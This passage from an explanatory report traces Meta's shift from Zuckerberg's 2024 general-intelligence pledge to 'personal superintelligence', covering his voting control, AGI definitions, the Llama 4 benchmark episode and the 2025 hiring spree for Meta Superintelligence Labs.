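# Mark Zuckerberg's turn from general intelligence to personal superintelligence at Meta

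## Meta's AI work and the terms of the debate

Meta Platforms is the American technology company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg founded it as Facebook in 2004 and is still its chairman and chief executive. In January 2024 he pledged that Meta would build general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the broad range of mental work people do, and would open-source it. By the middle of 2025 he was talking about superintelligence instead. He founded a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), to build it, and gave the company a new goal, "personal superintelligence for everyone". It is hard to tell what he meant by these terms or how soon he expected such AI, partly because people in the industry use the same terms for different things.

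### An advertising company with one controlling shareholder

Meta's apps are free, and nearly all of the company's revenue comes from advertisers who pay to reach the people using them. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue, and an average of 3.64 billion people a day used its apps in September, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

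This business has paid for the AI work. A laboratory that sells access to its models has to win customers with them, while Meta could draw on an operating profit of $83.28 billion in 2025, according to the *Proxy Statement* (2026) it sent to shareholders before their annual meeting. Meta has since had less cash to spare. Its capital expenditure (money spent on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips) reached $34.91 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Xinhua reported that free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell to minus $2.12 billion.

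Zuckerberg has unusual control over how Meta spends its money for a company this size. Meta's Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, carry one vote each. Its Class B shares carry ten, and he holds 99.8 per cent of them. On 1 April 2026 there were about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares. The Class B shares were about 13.5 per cent of the total but carried some 3,424 million of 5,620 million votes, which gave Zuckerberg 60.8 per cent of the vote. BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Meta listed, had 2.8 per cent. Gerut (2026) explains in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that Zuckerberg can elect every director by himself and settle most questions that come to a shareholder vote.

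He used this power in October 2026. Meta wanted to create a Class C share with no votes, which it could sell to investors, give to employees or use to buy other companies without diluting anyone's voting power. On 20 October seven of Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1 per cent of the votes, approved the change by written consent. No other shareholder approval was required, and Meta told its other shareholders in its *Information Statement* (2026) that it was not asking for theirs.

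The plan is closely tied to Meta's spending on AI. For years Meta bought back its own shares, which offset the dilution from new share issues and helped raise Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 53.7 per cent in 2013 to over 60 per cent. But Meta now wants that cash for data centres, and Gerut reports that it has bought back no shares for four straight quarters. By her account, Meta could have raised about $700 billion in new equity before he lost his majority, so the Class C shares look more like insurance for a long period of heavy spending than a response to an immediate threat.

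Zuckerberg faces some checks. A committee of independent directors bargained with him over the plan for months, and its members at one point discussed resigning. Under the agreed terms, he may sell a fifth of his new shares at once, and the rest only if he gives up an equal number of voting shares. Other shareholders are fighting the plan in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* reports that the court will hear their request for an injunction in early January 2027, before the shares are created on the 19th. Scott (2026), in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide*, reports a trial in April.

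But these disputes are about shares. The directors oversee AI strategy, and Zuckerberg elects the directors. He regards this as an advantage, and in the June 2025 memo that founded MSL, which Fortune published in full, he told staff that the company's structure let it move with "vastly greater conviction and boldness". The chief executive of an ordinary public company who wanted to bet on superintelligence would have to keep persuading people who could remove him. Zuckerberg doesn't, so nobody at Meta can overrule him if he is wrong about when it will arrive. His control also makes Meta's spending better evidence of its chief executive's beliefs than a company's spending usually is, although he must still respond to rivals and serve advertisers.

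### FAIR, GenAI and Llama at the end of 2023

Two groups did most of Meta's work on large AI models at the end of 2023. Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) was a laboratory that Meta started in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun, and it published much of its work openly. GenAI was a product group that Zuckerberg formed in February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to put generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) into Meta's apps.

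FAIR and GenAI both worked on Llama, Meta's family of large language models. FAIR researchers made the first Llama, which Meta offered to other researchers in February 2023. GenAI made Llama 2, released that July, which most businesses could download and use for free. That made Meta the best-known large company giving away models of this kind. Llama 3 was still in training in January 2024, when Zuckerberg moved FAIR and GenAI closer together and made his pledge.

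LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not share the industry's excitement. VentureBeat's report on the pledge noted that he had often doubted that general intelligence would come soon, especially within five years. He and Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, already differed in public about the prospects for general intelligence.

FAIR and the Llama teams became part of MSL in 2025. In April 2026 MSL released the first model of a new family, Muse, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presents as a step towards personal superintelligence.

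### What the words mean

General intelligence, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that can do the broad range of mental work that people do. By contrast, a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else is narrow AI. A generally intelligent system could do a firm's accounts, plan a house move and learn an unfamiliar card game. In January 2024 Zuckerberg named reasoning, planning, coding and memory among the abilities such a system would need, VentureBeat reported, but he set no threshold for any of them, so there is no clear point at which Meta could be said to have succeeded or failed.

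General intelligence means matching people across a broad range of tasks, whereas superintelligence means surpassing them. Definitions differ on how far. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that Meta defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. A month earlier, Fortune had defined it as AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks. A system that is better than any person at law, medicine and programming but poor at noticing that a colleague is upset might well meet Fortune's definition, but it would not meet Meta's.

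Zuckerberg has not kept to the strict sense of "superintelligence". His August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, imagines a "superintelligent lawyer" and a "cybersecurity superintelligence", each superhuman in one field. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (ABC News, 2026) calls the essay a manifesto. In his looser sense, chess programs have been superintelligent since the 1990s. The definition matters because loosening it makes the arrival date earlier without any change in the technology. Here the word has the strict sense unless a source clearly uses another.

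Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that makes their successors better, so that each gain speeds up the next. It is easy to confuse with ordinary AI-assisted research, in which a tool makes the engineers faster once and leaves it at that. Suppose a laboratory needs ten months for each new generation of model:

- A coding assistant saves it a fifth of that time. Each generation now takes eight months, and ten generations take 80.
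- Alternatively, each generation takes over more of the research and cuts the time for the next one by another fifth. The generations take 8 months, then 6.4, then 5.1, and so on. The tenth comes about a month after the ninth, and all ten take under 36 months.

The numbers are invented. The disagreement is over whether the saving would hold from one generation to the next, or shrink as the laboratory ran short of chips or had to wait for experiments to finish. In his public letter of 30 July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote of "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". Such early improvements could lead to either outcome.

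A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers that training produced, called weights or parameters. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. With a free chatbot, by contrast, the company keeps the model on its own computers and can change it or switch it off. Muse Spark Open, a recent open-weight model, has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it will run on a high-end Apple desktop computer. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, lists four services that offer the download.

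Meta usually calls a model open source if it has published the weights, and so do many journalists, as in SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). In software, open source means that others get the source code and may change and share it. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would include the training code and training data, which a company can keep private while publishing the weights. A pledge to "open-source" general intelligence might therefore commit Meta to less than a programmer would assume.

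A frontier model is one at or near the best general performance available at the time. There is always a frontier, even if nobody ever builds superintelligence, and a model can fall behind it in a few months without getting any worse. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in the statement that accompanied Meta's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026). The company had introduced it that month in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (Meta, 2026) as its most capable model so far.

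Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) puts a small model, Muse Ember, on the "efficiency frontier", which means that no other model scores higher for less money per task. The term describes value for money, and many models that cost more can score higher. The best open-weight model is not necessarily at the frontier either. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Muse Spark Open as the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, but places American open models behind the best Chinese ones.

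### Forecasts, planning assumptions and aspirations

A forecast is an estimate of when something will happen. A planning assumption is a date to prepare for, which may be much earlier than the forecast date. An aspiration is something the speaker would like to bring about, and it need not have a date. People often mistake one of these for another, especially when the speaker runs a large company.

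Engineers in a hypothetical river town put the chance of a serious flood at one in a hundred each year. They forecast no flood next year and think one unlikely even over thirty years (the chance is about 26 per cent). But a flood would do $300 million of damage, so the expected damage is $3 million a year. A wall costs $2 million a year to build and maintain, so the council builds it.

A visitor who sees the wall can infer only the lowest chance of a flood that would justify the council's decision. If the council reasons in this way and has its costs right, it must put the yearly chance above $2 million divided by $300 million, or about two-thirds of one per cent. That minimum is far too low to show that the council thinks a flood is likely. The larger the possible loss compared with the cost of the wall, the lower the minimum, and the less the visitor can infer about what anyone expects.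 The mayor's promise of a town where nobody fears the river is evidence of what the mayor wants, not of how likely a flood is.

The engineer's forecast, the council's wall and the mayor's promise can also go wrong in different ways. Ten years without a flood would count heavily against a forecast of one within five years, but hardly at all against the wall, which was worth building given what the council knew at the time. A critic of the wall would have to show that the council had the costs wrong, or that it could have waited for better information and still built in time. People can judge the mayor's promise only by whether the town is working towards it.

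Some of Zuckerberg's statements are easy to classify as forecasts or aspirations. In the August 2026 essay, he loosely forecast that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". His stated vision of bringing personal superintelligence to everyone is an aspiration. Readers could easily misclassify his statement in the July 2025 letter that the rest of the decade is likely to be "the decisive period" for the path the technology takes. He was forecasting when people will settle what superintelligence is for, and he left open whether it will exist by 2030.

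Meta's spending is harder to interpret. A company would build data centres quickly if it were sure superintelligence was close, or if it thought an early arrival unlikely but was unwilling to risk being short of computing power. It might also do so mainly to improve its advertising. The $34.91 billion Meta spent in a single quarter is consistent with all three motives.

### Dates

- January 2024: Zuckerberg pledges to build general intelligence and open-source it.
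- April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4.
- 30 June 2025: Zuckerberg announces Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- 30 July 2025: Zuckerberg publishes the letter *Personal Superintelligence*.
- 8 April 2026: Meta introduces Muse Spark.
- 10 August 2026: Zuckerberg publishes *The Future is for Everyone*, and Meta releases Muse Glimmer.
- 12 October 2026: Meta introduces Muse Wonder.
- 15 October 2026: Meta releases the weights of Muse Spark Open.
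- 21 October 2026: Meta reports its third-quarter results and announces the Class C shares.
- 9 November 2026: Meta introduces Muse Ember.

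## General intelligence: what Zuckerberg pledged in January 2024

Zuckerberg announced the new goal in an Instagram video on 18 January 2024. "Our long-term vision is to build general intelligence," he wrote in the caption, quoted by VentureBeat, where he also said Meta would open-source it responsibly. In the video he said Meta's next services required general intelligence. He also announced a reorganisation of Meta's research and said how many chips the company would have by the end of the year. He did not say when general intelligence would arrive.

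### The reorganisation and the chips

The change was more modest than the merger of FAIR and GenAI that Kahn (2024) described in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, and LeCun had reported to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, who also ran the headset and smart glasses division. They would now report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, according to Heath in *Inside Meta's big AI reorg*. Zuckerberg told Heath that he was putting the two laboratories next to each other at Bosworth's suggestion and didn't think it would "feel that different". Cox was more expansive in a note to staff, calling Llama the "primary launch vehicle for progress towards AGI".

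The chips were Nvidia H100s, then the standard hardware for training large models. Zuckerberg said Meta would have about 350,000 of them by the end of 2024, or the equivalent of about 600,000 including its other chips. In *Zuckerberg Outlines Meta's Grand AI Ambitions, Massive Infrastructure Investments*, McKay put the price of the H100s at about $9 billion. Kahn reported that analysts thought Meta had received 150,000 H100s in 2023, as many as Microsoft and three times as many as any other customer.

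Only part of this computing power was a bet on general intelligence. In March 2024 Meta described two new clusters for AI research and for training models such as Llama 3. Each had 24,576 chips, and together they made up about 14 per cent of the planned H100s. In an interview that April with Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Mark Zuckerberg*), Zuckerberg said that many of the other chips trained the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, and that many more ran finished models for Meta's enormous number of users.

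He also told Patel that Meta had ordered so many chips because it had run short of them for Reels, its short-video feature, while trying to catch up with TikTok. He decided to order twice what Reels needed in case another use came along, which he guessed at the time would involve content.

### Did the products need general intelligence?

Zuckerberg gave his reasons most fully to investors on 1 February, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). His argument runs as follows:

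1. Meta's next products will be assistants and agents (programs that carry out tasks with several steps). Every user will have an assistant, every creator an AI that followers can talk to, and every business an AI that sells things and answers complaints.
2. The best versions of these products need models that can reason, plan, code and remember, and that have many other cognitive abilities.
3. Therefore Meta must build full general intelligence.

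He said he had previously thought that Meta could build its tools by solving "only a subset of AI's challenges", because they were mostly for socialising, shopping or media.

The first premise is mostly a statement of Meta's own plans. Zuckerberg gave Patel some evidence for the second. Meta had not made coding a priority for Llama 2, because few people would ask WhatsApp for help with a program. It then found that training on code made models more rigorous and better at reasoning about other subjects, so it trained Llama 3 on a lot of code. His other example was a customer who contacts a business without knowing exactly what to ask for. An AI that only answers the literal question will do badly, because it needs to work out what the customer wants and how to achieve it over several messages.

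Both examples support the second premise, that a product can depend on abilities its designers thought irrelevant. But the conclusion is much stronger than the premises. An AI that handles a shop's returns has to reason, plan a little and remember the last conversation, without having to design an experiment or learn an unfamiliar card game. The coding result is a reason to train models broadly, but a broadly trained model can still fall well short of people in many areas.

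Zuckerberg also gave Patel a competitive reason. He said that if a rival made good progress on reasoning while Meta offered a basic chatbot, Meta's product would be "lame" by comparison. That is a reason to keep a model at or near the frontier, and it would apply even if general intelligence were impossible.

A better defence of the conclusion is that nobody knows which abilities will matter. Meta guessed wrong about coding, and might guess wrong again if it picked another subset. This seems to me a fair argument for aiming research at general intelligence, but it doesn't show that Meta must wait for general intelligence before building the products.

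LeCun later co-wrote an attack on the whole idea. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intelligence need not be general to be extremely useful, and cites human beings as proof, since people are good only at the tasks that mattered to their survival. It adds that a system with limited computing power will usually do better on a narrow task if it spends none of that power on unrelated ones. The first point weakens Zuckerberg's conclusion. The second is less convincing here, because Meta found that coding, which had looked unrelated, improved performance on other tasks. How much specialisation helps depends on how much the tasks have in common, and the tasks people give an assistant probably have a good deal in common.

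Bosworth has since put less weight on the model. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that a state-of-the-art model is very important but having one "doesn't mean you win". If he is right, Meta would still have to solve a large part of the product problem even with a much more general model.

Recruitment was one reason to promise general intelligence, even if better models would have been enough. Zuckerberg told The Verge on the day of the announcement that it was important to convey the goal because many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems. Kahn thought that much of the announcement was aimed at these researchers, including the chip numbers, since they need scarce chips to do their work. The pledge could still be sincere, but the goal could help Meta hire whether or not the company expected to reach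 it soon.

### Breadth without a threshold

In the same Verge interview, Zuckerberg said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of general intelligence. He said one could quibble about whether it meant human level, "human-plus" or some far-future superintelligence. Breadth mattered more to him, because he saw intelligence as many different capabilities, including reasoning and intuition. He expected it to come gradually and doubted that any specific threshold would feel profound. Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* (2024) said that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI couldn't clearly define the term either, and that there was no agreed test for it.

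Zuckerberg listed planning among the abilities he wanted, but he never said how well a system must plan. Imagine a system that writes excellent code but plans badly. When asked to organise a house move, it books the van for the week before the new lease begins. That system lacks the breadth Zuckerberg wanted, but a supporter could reply that it plans well enough, since he set no standard.

The second system is average at everything. Its breadth makes it generally intelligent if human level is enough, but not if the standard is "human-plus". It would also make a disappointing assistant, because people mostly want help with things they can't do themselves, and the average person can't write a program or draft a contract. The brilliant coder is further from Zuckerberg's definition but would probably sell better, so his definition and his product argument favour different systems.

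To make the idea measurable, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing AI on ten mental faculties and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They count planning among the "executive functions", so the coder would probably score below the human median on that faculty, which they treat as a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each. The average system is exactly at the median, though Burnell and colleagues do not make the median a pass mark for general intelligence.

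*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a higher standard, requiring the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives ten abilities equal weight, and only a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth would score 90 per cent and fail. A system that only matched the average adult would presumably fail too, since the average adult is less proficient than a well-educated one.

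*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies this standard to the systems that researchers scored in 2025 and finds that they fail it. The systems were strong on knowledge but had serious gaps, notably in storing long-term memories. Zuckerberg's list also included memory, but he set no threshold, so a critic would have to supply one before using that result against his pledge.

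### The sceptics inside Meta

Zuckerberg adopted a term that Meta's head of AI had dismissed a few years earlier. Jerome Pesenti ran both research and applied AI at Facebook in 2020, and remained its vice-president of AI until the summer of 2022. "I don't believe in AGI," he told Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* He thought it wrong to treat human intelligence as a single general-purpose system, and disliked the term's association with the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake people. That May, in an argument about Elon Musk, he tweeted that there was "no such thing as AGI" (*Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism*, The Independent). In another tweet, quoted by The Next Web, he called it a meaningless concept.

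Meta had been working towards something similar long before the pledge. Kahn wrote in 2020 that LeCun set up FAIR with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence, and Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that FAIR had worked on general intelligence for more than a decade. The pledge made general intelligence a goal for Meta's products as well as its research. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had not originally thought of it as a product and had expected the research to produce useful inventions along the way. He told investors that general intelligence would now be "the theme of our product work as well".

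Zuckerberg also agreed with much of Pesenti's objection. "I don't think AGI is one thing," he told Patel. In his view, people have different skills, so there is no single human level to reach, and developers add capabilities one after another, such as images, video, 3D and the understanding of emotions. Pesenti believed much the same but preferred other goals, such as software that transfers a skill from one task to another or learns from less data, where a laboratory can measure progress. Zuckerberg kept the term AGI and gave no comparable measure.

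LeCun remained unenthusiastic after the pledge. At Davos in the week of the announcement, he said that AI was "nowhere near human level intelligence" and that he would be happy to see something as smart as a cat by the end of his career, Axios reported. By April he was saying "there is no such thing as AGI", according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024).

In the middle of 2024 Zuckerberg criticised people in the industry who talked of building "one true AI", as if they were creating God. Siegler, in *Talking His Own Facebook*, thought this contradicted the January pledge. I am less sure, because Zuckerberg was objecting to a single AI that everybody uses, and one general model could power millions of different assistants. But, as Siegler noticed, he did seem to be avoiding the term "general intelligence" by then.

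### Gradual progress and the energy limit

Patel asked whether a future Llama would be able to replace a programmer at Meta. Zuckerberg answered that all of this would be "progressive over time". He expected AI to surpass people at most skills eventually. Some people feared that it would go from somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight, but he thought physical constraints made that unlikely.

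Zuckerberg described energy constraints in the most detail. He said that chip shortages were easing and that companies would run into limits on power before they ran out of reasons to invest. Many data centres drew 50 or 100 megawatts, and a big one perhaps 150. As far as he knew, nobody had built a one-gigawatt centre, which would need the output of a sizeable nuclear power plant. He was sure somebody would, but not in the following year. Permits for new power plants and transmission lines take many years.

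On the February call, Zuckerberg said that the best language models had been using roughly ten times as much computing power each year. If electricity use rose at the same rate, a 100-megawatt training centre would need one gigawatt after one year and ten gigawatts after two. More efficient chips and longer training runs would reduce the power needed, but a company that waits several years for a power line can't sustain that growth for long.

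Electricity limits progress that comes from using more computing power, but a better training method can improve a model on the same chips. Patel raised a similar point when he asked whether models could produce better training data, learn from it, and then produce better data still. Zuckerberg accepted that they could, within the limits of a model's design, but doubted that this would let a small model catch up with the best large ones. He said he was very optimistic that models would keep improving quickly, but did not think "the runaway case" particularly likely. He also said nobody knew how long the exponential growth would last.

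Energy limits therefore gave Zuckerberg a reason to expect slower progress toward general intelligence, but not a way to date its arrival, because he never said how much computing power it would take.

### The date implied by the pledge

The announcement gave dates for chips and smart glasses, but not for general intelligence. The chips were due by the end of 2024. Zuckerberg thought lots of people would talk to AIs throughout the day using smart glasses by the end of the decade, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg is the latest billionaire who wants to create artificial general*. People were already talking to chatbots in 2024, so this forecast was more about glasses than about intelligence.

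He came closest to a schedule on the February call. He said full general intelligence would take more research, which Meta was already doing for Llama 5, 6 and 7, "in the coming years and beyond". Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. At that pace, Llama 5 would have come in 2026 and Llama 7 in 2028. That suggests the late 2020s as an early date, but "and beyond" leaves the deadline open, and he did not say that Llama 7 would be generally intelligent.

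The other clue suggests a later date. When Patel asked what would happen with AI over "these next couple of decades", Zuckerberg replied that on a cosmic scale the change would happen quickly, "over a couple of decades or something". Taken literally, that means the mid-2040s. But he may only have been repeating Patel's phrase, and he was talking about AI's effect on the world, which could come well after general intelligence itself.

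However, Fortune (2024) reported that Zuckerberg presented general intelligence to investors as more than a far-off science project, because Meta would put it into its products. Since he saw general intelligence as arriving gradually, this plan is compatible with almost any date for achieving it. Meta could add a little more reasoning or memory to its assistant every year and call each addition progress towards general intelligence, without getting there for decades.

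Zuckerberg's January 2024 pledge was an aspiration with no date. His remarks over the next three months fit general intelligence arriving in 2028 about as well as in the 2040s. If Meta still had not built it in December 2026, it would not have missed any deadline he had set by the end of those three months.

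## Meta Superintelligence Labs and the hiring spree of 2025

By April 2025 Meta's new models were falling behind its rivals', a more immediate problem than reaching general intelligence. Zuckerberg responded by starting a new laboratory and hiring researchers from those rivals, reportedly offering some of them hundreds of millions of dollars each. Pay on that scale could have made sense for Meta even if superintelligence were decades away, so it is not strong evidence that he thought superintelligence was close.

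### The reception of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in early April. One of its models, Maverick, quickly took second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered a special, unreleased version of Maverick. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) reported that this version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, which suggests that Meta had tuned it to win votes.

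LMArena then tested the version that people could download. It ranked around 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. LMArena complained in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the first version to please voters. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The Verge added that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules.

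The Decoder found that the models also struggled with long texts, though they did fairly well on standard tests. Unlike OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, Meta still had no "reasoning" model, one trained to work through a problem before answering. It also kept delaying Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and Fortune reported that it had lost key Llama researchers to competitors. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, thought that losing the lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek was what really convinced Meta it had to change.

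Zuckerberg became more open about this over time. In *Inside Zuckerberg's AI Playbook*, Lessin (2025) asked him that July whether he had felt behind after Llama 4, and he replied that the field kept moving faster than Meta expected. By September, according to Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he said that Meta had not been on the trajectory it needed "to be at the frontier", so he had decided to step back and build a new laboratory.

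### From a phone call to a new laboratory

In April 2025 Zuckerberg began asking people for advice. One of them was Alexandr Wang, the co-founder and chief executive of Scale AI, a company that labels the data other developers use to train their models. Wang was in a staff meeting when Zuckerberg messaged him to ask for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes, by Zuckerberg's recollection, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, relates its two main principles:

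- Talent density matters more than numbers. A small team of exceptional researchers will do better than a large one.
- Meta should be willing to start from scratch.

Zuckerberg told Lessin that he wanted "the smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their head". A large team has to divide a model into parts, and then nobody can notice when a decision about the training data has spoiled something elsewhere. He also thought that managers' technical skills decay quickly, so he wanted few layers of management. He put the number of top researchers he needed at "50 or 70 or whatever it is".

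The decision took longer than the story of a single call suggests. Wang has said that they had several calls in which Zuckerberg kept asking what Meta should do, and that he didn't know where the calls were heading until they discussed the terms of a deal. They then finished the whole process in about five or six weeks, according to 龙 in *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*.

In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Wang and a few colleagues moved to Meta, and Scale remained independent. Scale distributed the money to its shareholders as a dividend, and TechCrunch's *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* put Wang's share at probably more than $100 million. Meta also got almost half of a working business, but it would probably not have bought the stake on those terms if Wang had stayed at Scale.

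Meta also tried to buy the start-ups Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity, but both turned it down. It then hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, and Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub. Fortune reported that Meta invested billions in Friedman's venture capital firm to recruit him.

Zuckerberg announced the result to staff on 30 June, in the memo where he wrote that superintelligence was coming into sight. MSL would contain the teams that built Llama, the AI product teams, FAIR, and a new laboratory for the next generation of models. Wang would lead MSL as chief AI officer, with Friedman in charge of products and applied research. The memo named eleven other recruits:

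- From OpenAI: Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shengjia Zhao.
- From Google DeepMind: Jack Rae and Pei Sun.
- From Anthropic: Joel Pobar, who had previously spent 11 years at Meta.
- From Sesame, a start-up that makes voice assistants: Johan Schalkwyk, formerly of Google.

The new laboratory's job was "to get to the frontier in the next year or so", and Meta would keep improving Llama 4 in the meantime. The memo gave no date for superintelligence.

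### What Meta offered and paid

The most famous figure from the hiring spree came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI. In June 2025 he said on a podcast that Meta had been making "giant offers" to his staff, with signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had reasons to publicise such a figure, since it made Meta look desperate and the people who stayed at OpenAI look loyal. He also said that Meta had failed to get his best people. Fortune (2025) called this at least partly wrong, after Bloomberg reported that four OpenAI researchers had joined Wang's team. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Altman then told his staff that Meta had got a few great people but had gone "quite far down their list".

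Meta disputed the numbers without offering its own. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said people had "misrepresented" the packages "all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Bosworth told employees that only a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium, and TechCrunch concluded that Meta was not generally giving $100 million signing bonuses. Zuckerberg told Lessin that many of the reported specifics were inaccurate but didn't say whether the true figures were higher or lower.

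The figures for particular people come from news reports:

- Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, agreed to a package worth $200 million over several years, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2025) cited. Nobody at Apple except its chief executive earned as much.
- Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, refused $125 million. After he met Zuckerberg, Meta offered up to $250 million over four years and he accepted. This is the New York Times's account, as relayed in IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*.
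- Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, refused a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and a strong share price. He joined months later on undisclosed terms. 杨 (2026), in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, takes these details from the Wall Street Journal. The $1.5 billion is therefore the most he might have earned from an offer he turned down, and no guide to what Meta paid him.

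Estimates of the typical offer vary a lot. SemiAnalysis put it at $200 million over four years, which is hard to reconcile with TechCrunch's reporting. Fortune mentioned offers of up to $300 million over four years, but *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* found no offer that large among the 16 hires it counted.

A four-year total can also be misleading. Much of this pay is in Meta shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments, and anyone who leaves early normally loses the rest. If Deitke's package vested evenly, he would get at most $62.5 million a year. Some of the stock on offer may take longer than four years to vest.

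Even so, somebody paid $100 million over four years would earn more than 60 times the median pay of a research scientist at Meta, which Fortune put at about $400,000 a year. The recruits also got computing power, which Zuckerberg told Lessin was an underreported reason for joining. He said recruits used to ask how large their responsibilities would be, but now wanted as few people reporting to them and as many chips as possible.

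### Reorganisations, cuts and departures

In July 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) published a warning that public contests for expensive recruits can leave existing staff feeling undervalued, and that Meta might lose people as a result. At least eight employees left MSL within two months of its launch, according to a Business Insider count summarised by TipRanks. Most were veterans who had helped build Meta's AI infrastructure. Meta said some attrition was normal for an organisation of MSL's size.

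Shengjia Zhao, one of the eleven new recruits in the memo, had threatened to go back to OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Zhao stayed and became MSL's chief scientist.

In August Wang reorganised MSL into four groups: the new laboratory (by then called TBD Lab), FAIR, products and infrastructure. Fortune (2025) described the reorganisation as the latest of several, in an operation that still employed thousands of people. Talent density evidently applied to TBD Lab and not to MSL as a whole. Meta also paused hiring across MSL except for "business critical" roles. According to the memo quoted in The Verge's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, the pause was temporary and Meta was planning its 2026 budget after a year of rapid growth.

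Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL in October 2025. It spared TBD Lab, and Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. In November LeCun, Meta's best-known internal sceptic, announced that he was leaving after twelve years to start his own company. In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 more jobs across the company.

Meta kept recruiting senior people through 2026. In January, it gave Gross joint charge of Meta Compute, a new organisation for its data centres, Fortune (2026) reported. The computer scientist Dawn Song became vice-president of AI research in June, according to Hale's *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (2026). In August, Meta hired Luke Metz, who reports to Wang. Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026, so Meta was his third employer of the year, according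 to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026) and Fortune's January report on the exodus from Thinking Machines.

Tulloch left in September 2026, within about a year of joining. A person briefed on the matter told Albergotti that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant (*AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026). On an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, he would have forfeited most of his shares, but his actual terms are not public. Santosh Janardhan, who runs Meta's infrastructure and has been at the company since 2009, announced in November that he would leave in early 2027, according to 财经网's *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将离职* (2026).

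The closest thing to a public count of the original recruits dates from late August 2025, when Meta confirmed that one active member of TBD Lab, Ethan Knight, had left, according to The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Knight was not one of the eleven, so any of them who worked in TBD Lab were presumably still there. That count is too old to show how many of the eleven remain in December 2026.

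### Does the pay imply an early date?

The argument from pay to timeline runs roughly as follows:

1. Meta offered some researchers $100 million or more.
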